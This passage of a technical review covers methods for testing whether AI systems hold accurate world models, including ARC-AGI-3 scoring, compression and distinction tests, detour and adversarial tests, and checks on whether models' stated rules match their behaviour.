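*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of short games in which exploration affects the score. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models and the other half for its competition.

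A level's score depends on how many actions the player took compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level. An agent that takes 100 actions where the median person takes 10 scores 1%. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating people. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

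Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so an agent that matches people on the first three levels and fails the other two scores 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The human standard is again selective. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Some people therefore can't solve games that count as solvable by humans, and each level's baseline excludes anyone who failed that level.

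When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch, so its AutumnBench score is probably a poor guide to how well the newest models could do on AutumnBench.

Much of the difference between scores comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. The newest results, in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), show the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with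 the other, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

OpenAI had seen a smaller version of this effect in July, when the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Extra reasoning before each move seems to matter less than keeping what the model has already worked out. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. A low score with the standard harness may therefore mean that a model lost its conclusions between moves, not that it couldn't predict what the moves would do.

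### How much winning says about prediction

A system can get a perfect score without predicting anything. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by repeating moves recorded from human players. This is one reason the foundation does not use the public games to rank models.

An efficient win on an unfamiliar game is much better evidence that a system can predict what its actions will do. The ARC Prize Foundation tested levels with random play and, apart from some easy opening levels, accepted only those that random play solved no more than once in 10,000 tries. Trying every action in turn takes too many moves to score well. The foundation found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do without foreseeing the effects of most of those actions. It also saw the model write down game mechanics as logical rules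 and invent a shorthand for tracking the game's state.

Agents may not need such written rules to win. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent on the public games. One kept a description of the game in words. The others also had to write a program that simulated the game, and the most demanding version had to simplify that program and check it by replaying past actions through it to see whether it reproduced every recorded frame. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the version with replay checks always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly. The version that used only words beat the one with an unchecked simulator in both tests with GPT-5.5. Each version played each game only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

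With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the version that used words completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. That version could still write small programs, so it may have simulated parts of the games. The games also came out before the model, so they might have been in its training data. Even so, the result makes it hard to tell from a win what form an agent's predictions take, or whether the agent has checked them.

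Passing a replay check is limited evidence, as Rodionov notes, because a simulator can reproduce everything that has happened and still be wrong about a state the agent has never visited. Even a list of past frames would pass. A failed check is more useful, since the mismatch shows exactly where the agent's understanding went wrong.

A model can also win a level while relying on a mistaken rule. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare the two models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game. According to Rodionov's summary, the models sometimes completed an early level without learning a rule that worked on later ones. In other cases, they saw what an action did in one place but never worked out the general rule, or they treated the game as a familiar one.

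Comparing action counts doesn't show how a player thinks either. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that efficiency can reveal differences that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but that similar behaviour doesn't show that people and models have learned the same abstractions. An agent needs to foresee only the effects that matter to its route, so it could finish a game in very few moves without knowing what would happen if it clicked on an object it never needed.

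An evaluator can measure prediction during the game by having a copy of the agent predict the next frame before an action, then comparing the prediction with the actual frame. Changed cells especially need a separate score here. If a three-by-three block moves clear of its old position, only 18 of the 4,096 cells change, so a prediction that nothing will happen is 99.6% correct.

Rodionov's agent with replay checks had a program in its workspace that did something similar. It predicted the next frame, carried out one action and cancelled the rest of the plan if the resulting frame didn't match the prediction. The prompts never mentioned this program, so the agent had to find it. A log of those comparisons would measure prediction more directly than the game score does, but only for actions the agent chose, which are likely the ones it understands best. The evaluator should also test predictions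 for some actions the agent would not have taken, and start some predictions from states off its usual route, as detour tests do.

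## Testing whether it treats equivalent situations alike

A system with a task model should treat two histories alike when they lead to the same state. For example, pressing the lamp's switch twice leaves the lamp in the same state as not pressing it. An evaluator can check this from the system's behaviour alone, without asking it about the state or looking inside it.

### The lamp as an automaton

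Computer scientists call a task like this a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of symbols and a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. For each state and symbol, a rule either gives the next state or forbids the symbol in that state.

A press is always allowed in the lamp task, so the example needs entries that can make a log invalid. Suppose the log has three kinds of entry: "press", "lit" and "dark". A press switches the lamp on or off, and the other two entries record what someone saw on looking into the room. The lamp is off at the start. "Press, lit, press, dark" is a valid log, but "press, dark" is not.

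In the 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to recognise states from sequences alone. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both, and the smallest automaton that fits the task has one state for each group of equivalent histories. The lamp needs two states. An empty log and two presses lead to the same state, because the same continuations are valid after both. A single press leads to the other state, because "lit" can follow one press but not two.

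### Why valid next moves prove little

A simpler test would check only whether the system's next move is valid. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of the game Connect-4 to show how badly this test can mislead. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until every column is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column, so the state is the number of disks in each column.

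Imagine a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random. If each column holds 1,000 disks, the share of possible states in which no column is full is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

In all of those states, any column the program picks is legal, so it would get a nearly perfect score for valid moves without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a system that allowed exactly the valid next moves after every possible history would have recovered the whole automaton. The Connect-4 program shows that a system can be nearly right about next moves without having nearly recovered the automaton.

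Two boards with few disks allow the same moves for a long time, until a column fills up on one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are valid from both states the interior. The boundary consists of the continuations that are valid from the first state and become invalid from the second only at their last symbol. They test for errors at the boundary, however many moves it takes to reach it.

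### Compression and distinction

The tests compare the true boundary between two states with the one implied by the system's behaviour after two histories. They use two scores:

- Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the system accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Boundary precision is the share of the system's own boundary that really is valid after the first history and invalid after the second.

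Suppose a system reads the lamp's log but treats the switch as one that only turns the lamp on. The evaluator compares an empty log (lamp off) with a log of one press (lamp on), using continuations of up to two entries. The true boundary contains "dark" and "press, lit". The system correctly accepts "dark" after the empty log and rejects it after one press. But it accepts "press, lit" after both logs, because it treats every press as turning the lamp on. Its own boundary therefore contains only "dark", one of the two continuations in the true boundary, so its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1.

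The evaluator then compares the empty log with a log of two presses. The lamp is off after both, so the true boundary is empty. The system accepts "dark" after the empty log but rejects it after two presses. Its boundary therefore wrongly contains "dark", so its precision is 0.

Vafa and colleagues call the first comparison a distinction test and the second a compression test. The compression test has no recall score because there is no true boundary to find. A system whose boundary is correctly empty gets a precision of 1. An evaluator needs both tests. The random Connect-4 program behaves the same way after every history, so it passes every compression test but has zero recall on the distinction test.

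Two approximations make the tests practical. A language model gives every symbol some probability, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold below which a symbol counts as rejected. Vafa and colleagues mostly used 0.01. There are also too many continuations to check them all, so for the compression test they sampled 30 from the model after one history in a pair and checked whether every step stayed above the threshold after the other history. One failure gave the pair a score of 0, so more samples could have lowered the results but not raised them.

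### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014 and wrote each ride as its origin and destination, followed by a list of compass directions. They trained language models from scratch to predict the next direction. One model was trained only on shortest routes. A second was trained on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, as if traffic had slowed some streets. A third was trained on random walks through the city, which made up by far the largest training set. The state of a ride is its current intersection and its destination.

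The shortest-path model did less well on the new tests, even though 97% of its routes between new pairs of intersections were the shortest possible and a probe could usually read the taxi's position from its activations.

| Training routes | Valid next move | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
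| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests. When Vafa and colleagues compared continuations one move long, it passed all the tests, because its inconsistencies appeared only later in the route.

They also drew a map from routes that the random-walk model generated between 6,400 pairs of intersections. An algorithm fitted streets to the moves in these routes, adding a false street only when no real one matched. Some streets on the resulting map left an intersection in one direction but ran in another, and some would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random mistakes to valid routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes could not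 explain the false streets. The control does not rule out systematic errors, such as confusing one intersection with another.

### Detours

A detour test forces a system off its route to see whether it can continue from there. At each step, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's move, with a set probability, with a random valid one that left enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid at each detour rate.

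| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path model's result in the 1% column is worse than it looks. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, and a route of that length has a 68% chance of containing no detour. The model completed 69% of routes, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

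A harsher version of the test replaced the model's move with the valid move to which it assigned the lowest probability. At the highest detour rate, the random-walk model still completed 51% of routes. It did better than the other two models on both the detours and the new metrics. This is some evidence that the metrics measure something useful, though not strong evidence, because there were only three models and the best one had far more training data.

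### Losing the place on a good map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), after examining the same model's activations. They found accurate representations of the intersections and the streets between them, and showed by intervention that the model uses its representation of the current intersection to choose moves. They argue that the model has a good map but sometimes fails to track its position on it.

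They inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, including 94 pairs that failed the compression test. In every pair, the activations after both routes identified the intersection correctly. The failures arose later, during the continuation, so a model can fail the test without having mistaken one state for two.

To check this, Beckmann and colleagues kept the pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. As it moved farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still identified the right intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases. A longer continuation gives the model more chances to get lost. The model was most likely to get lost when it had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, which accounted for only 0.1% of states in rides like those it was trained on. Detours have a similar effect because repeatedly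 forcing unlikely moves takes the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, but a single forced move did no special harm.

When the researchers strengthened the model's representation of its true position after each move, its compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and its success rate on the harsher detours rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but many failures remained. The defence doesn't apply to the shortest-path model. A probe for where each street leads was right 89% of the time on the random-walk model and 24% on the shortest-path model, which completed none of the harsher detours. The behavioural tests therefore ranked the models correctly, but they couldn't show whether a model lacked a map or had trouble using one.

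Other training methods have since raised the scores. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi data for a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that gains in compression can come with a small loss of distinction precision, which is another reason to report both scores.

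### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested two models of the board game Othello that other researchers had trained and whose internal workings they had studied. Both models almost always predicted legal moves. The model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, with a distinction precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, the championship model finished 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

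In both the taxi and Othello experiments, models learned the rules better from random examples than from expert ones. In their work on chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) suggest this is because a model that learns only from good play has no way to tell illegal moves from bad but legal ones.

Vafa and colleagues tested general-purpose language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. "B is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because both put B in the middle and leave open who sits in the other two seats. A model that tracks the state should accept the same further statements after either one. The researchers gave each model pairs of equivalent sets of statements and asked whether up to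 five further statements were possible.

All eight models dated from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are too old to describe current models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B. (The paper's text puts every model at or below 0.40, but its table contradicts this.) The results show that a system can solve complete puzzles reliably while handling the partial states along the way inconsistently.

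### How a system extends a new rule

The tests so far examine a system on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead examine its inductive bias when it learns something new from very little data. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. The researchers call their method an inductive bias probe, though it doesn't read the model's activations.

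On the lamp, an evaluator could invent a code in which some histories are "red" and others "blue", with the colour depending only on whether the lamp ends up on. After a few examples, a system that groups histories by the lamp's state would extend the code correctly to a run of seventeen presses. A system that groups them by length might call all long runs red. The full procedure has five steps:

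1. Choose the states that the system is supposed to have learned.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small set of labelled histories.
3. Train a copy of the system on that set.
4. Have the copy label new histories.
5. Repeat with many random labellings, and measure how often histories in the same state get the same label and how often histories in different states get different ones.

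No single answer is correct for a state that was missing from the examples, so the method checks only whether the labels follow the states. Vafa and colleagues applied it to five kinds of neural network, with 100 sets of 100 examples each. On their scale, 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. One test used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained on Othello. Its top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84.

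By this measure, the transformer had learned to play legally without developing a tendency to rely on the board position. Yet it was much better than an untrained transformer at learning tasks that depend on the board. It was 96% accurate at judging whether black or white had more pieces, while the untrained one was 75% accurate. The method may therefore miss some useful knowledge of the board.

The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to write out the whole board, its boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, though that model also represented individual intersections accurately. The grouping made some mistakes harmless, because a move that is legal at the wrong intersection may also be legal at the right one. *Tracking World States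 with Language Models* (2025) offers a way to detect boards that are only superficially right. It asks a model to write the current chess position and scores the answer by which sequences of several moves remain valid from it.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

Vafa and colleagues' best-known example comes from astronomy. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

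*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, until it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using a small share of the true values. If it had been using Newton's mechanics, the forces should have been easy to learn, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three didn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

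In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's path and 10 of 450 force values, and had to supply the other 440. They mostly did badly, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model able to use Newton's law could still have failed to recognise that it applied.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit model's failure partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training. When their model received 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it received only the last two positions,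 probes could read the force more accurately than the ellipse.

The model with the longer view had learned something like Kepler's description of the orbits, and it predicted distant positions more accurately than the Newtonian one because noise affected it less. It is the better choice for someone who only needs to know where a planet will be, although it would do worse on a test for Newton's mechanics. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian kind would work in situations unlike those in training. Their experiment shows that a system that fails a test for one world model may still have another. It doesn't show how the original model worked, because it used a simpler version of the task and read the models' activations instead of repeating the test on new data.

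### Searching for a history that causes an error

Balogh and Jelasity call a chess-playing model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they search for one with an adversary that plays against the model. The adversary makes only legal moves but tries to reach positions where the model will make an illegal one.

Their most effective adversary looks one move ahead. At each turn, it calculates how the model would respond to each legal move, then plays the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to some illegal reply. The attack succeeds when the model's first choice is illegal or when the model wrongly ends the game.

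Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on six collections of games. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. Against one of them, trained on 10 million random games, the adversary succeeded from 97% of 1,000 starting positions. An opponent that moved at random succeeded from 67%. One that always played the move to which the model gave the lowest probability, as in the harsher taxi detours, succeeded from only 52%. Such moves lead to unfamiliar positions, but they aren't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

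A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, with the adversary succeeding in just under 40% of games. When the games began with 60 random legal moves, the adversary's success rate rose to 86%. Much of the model's apparent robustness had come from staying close to positions like those people reach.

An adversary's success doesn't always mean that the model lost track of the pieces. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, about half the successes were false claims that the game had ended. Many models also became unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data. These errors are real violations of the rules, but they may have more to do with the length of the game than with the position. The success rate does not predict how often a model will fail in ordinary play, where nobody is searching for its mistakes. Even if a search finds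 nothing, a stronger adversary might succeed.

### Setting the threshold

The adversarial method avoids a choice that strongly affects the compression and distinction scores. In a smaller set of tests, Vafa and colleagues varied the probability below which a move counts as rejected. The random-walk taxi model's scores changed a great deal:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
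|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the model accepts almost everything, so it passes the compression tests but can no longer tell states apart. Vafa and colleagues point out that no threshold gives perfect scores, but at 0.0001 the model comes much closer to the true map than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. The shortest-path model scores 0.36 or less on all three measures at that threshold. The ranking of the two models is therefore more trustworthy than either model's exact score.

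A threshold can also penalise a model for predicting well. Suppose two chess games reach the same position, one between beginners and the other between grandmasters. A model that imitates human play might rightly give a blunder a probability of 3% in the first game and 0.3% in the second, because the earlier moves contain information about the players. With a threshold of 1%, the model accepts the blunder only in the first game, and so fails the compression test. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking which moves are legal, as in the seating puzzles, instead of relying on which moves the model expects.

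### Tasks without a known automaton

Compression and distinction tests require the evaluator to know every state and transition. The adversarial method requires only a program that distinguishes valid moves from invalid ones. Most of the work people give to agents has neither a full list of states and transitions nor such a program. Vafa and colleagues suspect that their ideas extend to these tasks, but they haven't shown it.

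An evaluator can find a few equivalent histories without having the whole automaton. For example, an agent may be able to book a flight and a hotel in either order, and if the bookings don't affect each other, both orders lead to the same state. The evaluator can create both histories, start several copies of the agent from each and compare what they do next. Copies with identical histories will differ by chance, and that variation is the baseline. If two copies with the same history choose the same next action 90% of the time, but two copies with different but equivalent histories do so only 60% of the time, the order of the bookings is affecting the agent when it shouldn't. The evaluator should follow the copies for several steps, because the taxi model's inconsistencies didn't show up in its next move.

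The test also needs pairs that look alike but differ in something important, such as two bookings for different dates. Otherwise an agent that ignored its history would pass. The evaluator must also check that supposedly equivalent histories give the agent the same information. Opening and closing a file leaves it unchanged, but the agent has now seen its contents and may have good reason to act differently.

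How much a failure matters depends on the conditions the system will face. The shortest-path taxi model would work well if drivers never missed a turn, but on real streets it would need to handle at least the common detours. An evaluator can test those detours directly, even if the model's map of the rest of the city is poor.

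## Testing whether it can state the rule and use it in other ways

In the tests so far, evaluators infer a system's rule from its moves or predictions. They can also ask a language model to state the rule. An answer such as "Each press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on" is easy to write and mark. But a system could repeat that sentence from its training text without being able to apply it, or track the lamp perfectly but describe the switch badly. Evaluators therefore compare the stated rule with what the system does, and have it use the rule in ways the original task did not require.

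### Collecting rules along with answers

The grid study by Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a pattern before and after a change, and must make the same change to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to give a finished grid and a written rule for each of 480 tasks. The researchers compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in an earlier study of the same puzzles.

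The researchers sorted the models' rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule also fits all the examples but relies on a different pattern. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude wrote exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits every example, so it counted as unintended rather than incorrect. o3 wrote that all the smallest objects disappear, which is incorrect.

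Sorting rules like these takes judgement. Four raters independently classified 192 of them, and two raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be. If chance alone would produce about 49% agreement, kappa is

(0.848 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.70,

which researchers usually consider substantial.

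The table shows the share of tasks on which each model gave a correct grid and the share on which it gave an intended rule. The models could run Python code in both conditions. The rule figures for text are derived from the study's published percentages.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
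| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the grids were text, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule with about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. Claude's totals for correct grids and intended rules on text are close only because two opposite kinds of error offset each other. It gave the intended rule with about 30% of its wrong grids and some other rule with about 19% of its correct ones.

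When given the puzzles as images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Raters saw signs of misread images, such as a wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object, in about half of o3's tasks and three-quarters of Gemini's. An evaluator who scored only the grids would have concluded that Gemini could hardly do these puzzles, although it found the intended rule in almost a quarter of them.

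### Gaps in the human data

The 7% figure for people is uncertain. For 19% of the correct grids people produced, raters could not classify the written rule because it was missing, unclear or beside the point. Leaving these cases out raises the figure to 9%. If people had used an unintended or incorrect rule in all of them, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since someone who sees the answer at a glance may not bother to explain it, but the data don't rule it out. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models read digits. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would notice numerical patterns too.

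The earlier study collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found a way to reconstruct such rules for ARC-AGI-1, the older and harder set of puzzles on which ConceptARC is based. They started from a program that solves the puzzle and had a language model propose changes to a few of its lines. They kept a changed program only if it produced the same wrong grid that a person had drawn. They found such a program for 49% of about 7,400 wrong attempts.

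Only 1.7% of the reproducible attempts came from a program that fitted all the examples. By contrast, when the grids were text, about 62% of o3's wrong grids on ConceptARC came with a rule that fitted all the examples, usually an unintended one. This suggests that people who get a puzzle wrong have usually missed something in the examples, while o3 had often found a different pattern that fitted them. The comparison is rough because the puzzles were different, and a search that stays close to the correct program would probably miss rules as odd as Gemini's. Several programs can also produce the same wrong grid, so the rule the method finds may not be the one the person used.

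### Is an unintended rule a failure?

A few examples never determine a rule completely, so a solver who finds an unintended rule that fits them has made no logical mistake. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) states that when several rules fit its examples, the one most natural to people counts as correct. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore partly reflect how far a system's sense of what is natural differs from people's.

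Even so, o3 was less accurate when it stated an unintended rule. With text, its grid was correct in 96% of the tasks where it stated an intended rule (264 of 275), but in only 55% of those where it stated an unintended one (76 of 137). Some difference is inevitable because the answer key assumes the intended rule. But people who show an assistant a few examples and ask it to continue the pattern also have an intended rule in mind, and working out that rule is part of the task.

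Whether an unintended rule matters also depends on which cases come up later. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule fits the examples because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, and it would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. Nothing in the puzzle shows that the rule is wrong, but an evaluator can predict that it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible and the top shape were full of holes.

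Some unintended rules depend on features that should not matter, such as the digits that stand for colours. To test how much models rely on these digits, Beger and colleagues replaced each one with a symbol such as "&" or "@" in the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. The change should not affect a solver that thinks in terms of objects, but unfamiliar symbols may also be harder to read, so numerical shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

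Testing each rule on more grids also helps. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested models with openly available weights. The most accurate model got 63.5% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Wrong rules are only part of the reason, because occasional slips also lower this score. A model that had every rule right but slipped on one grid in twenty would complete all ten only about 60% of the time. Repeating the failed grids would help separate the two causes, because a model with a wrong rule should keep failing the same grids, while slips should not usually recur on them.

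### When to trust a stated rule

A model might state one rule and use another. The simplest check is whether the stated rule describes the grid the model produced. In the ConceptARC study, the rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of the tasks that raters could judge, for both correct and incorrect grids. The researchers take this as evidence that the stated rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

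A stated rule that matches the model's grid is fairly weak evidence that the model used that rule, because it could have found the grid in another way and then written a rule to match. Different rules can also produce the same grid. If the top and bottom objects happen to be the smallest, a grid without them fits both "remove the top and bottom objects" and "remove the two smallest".

Research on written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, gives mixed results. In the file-lock study, swapping in reasoning from a different history changed the agent's command, so the reasoning influenced what the agent did. But in Dai and Fan's counting tests, most of the wrong answers did not follow from the reasoning that preceded them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between reasoning and answers.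 Models had to judge whether definitions of technical terms were correct, and some of the definitions had been altered to make them wrong. Sometimes a model identified the error while reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway.

In the same study, one altered definition said that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary element. Models with broad background knowledge apparently filled in the missing phrase and marked the definition correct. A person who grades stated rules and already knows the puzzle's rule can fill in a vague answer in the same way. It is safer to have someone who doesn't know the rule follow the statement literally, or to require the rule as a program and run it.

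To test whether a system follows the rule it states, an evaluator can choose new inputs on which that rule and its likely alternatives give different results. For the rule about top and bottom objects, these would be grids where the smallest objects are in the middle. If the system's output grids still follow the stated rule, the rule predicts the system's behaviour, which is most of what an evaluator needs, though it may not describe the process inside the model.

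The prediction may also hold only for that run. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the ConceptARC tasks, the overall share of rules in each class barely changed, but the rule for a given task fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Some of this variation may come from the raters, but one stated rule does not reliably predict what the model will write next time.

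### Keystones

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a student understands an idea. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the assumption behind this practice may not hold for language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. People can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so the set *F*ₕ of interpretations they might hold is small. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions that rules out every misunderstanding in *F*ₕ, so anyone whose interpretation is in *F*ₕ and who answers every question in *S* correctly must hold *f*\*.

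Suppose people always believe one of three things about the lamp's switch: a press flips the lamp, only turns it on, or only turns it off. A correct answer about what a press does when the lamp is off rules out the third belief, and a correct answer about what it does when the lamp is on rules out the second. Together the two questions are a keystone set, so a person who gets both right must believe that a press flips the lamp. The look-up table that stops at ten presses, extended to cover both starting states, would also get both right but would fail on the eleventh press. The two questions don't rule it out because it is not one of the three beliefs.

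The same two questions are therefore a sound test for people but not for a system that can be wrong in other ways. Mancoridis and colleagues call a system's understanding "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend, when it answers every keystone question correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. If language models can have potemkin understanding, a high score on an exam written for people is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

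### Definitions without use

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases by testing whether models that could define a concept correctly could also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the dominant strategy and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to use each concept in three ways: judging whether something is an example of it, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing a passage so that it became or stopped being an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then recognised that it did not rhyme.

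The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly, adjusted for guessing. If *a* is the model's accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of pure guessing, the rate is

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *c*).

A rate of 1 then means the model did no better than chance. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no judgements right, so the formula doubles the share of wrong answers on them. Mancoridis and colleagues did not adjust the rates for producing and editing examples.

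The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often went wrong when they had to use them.

| Use | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
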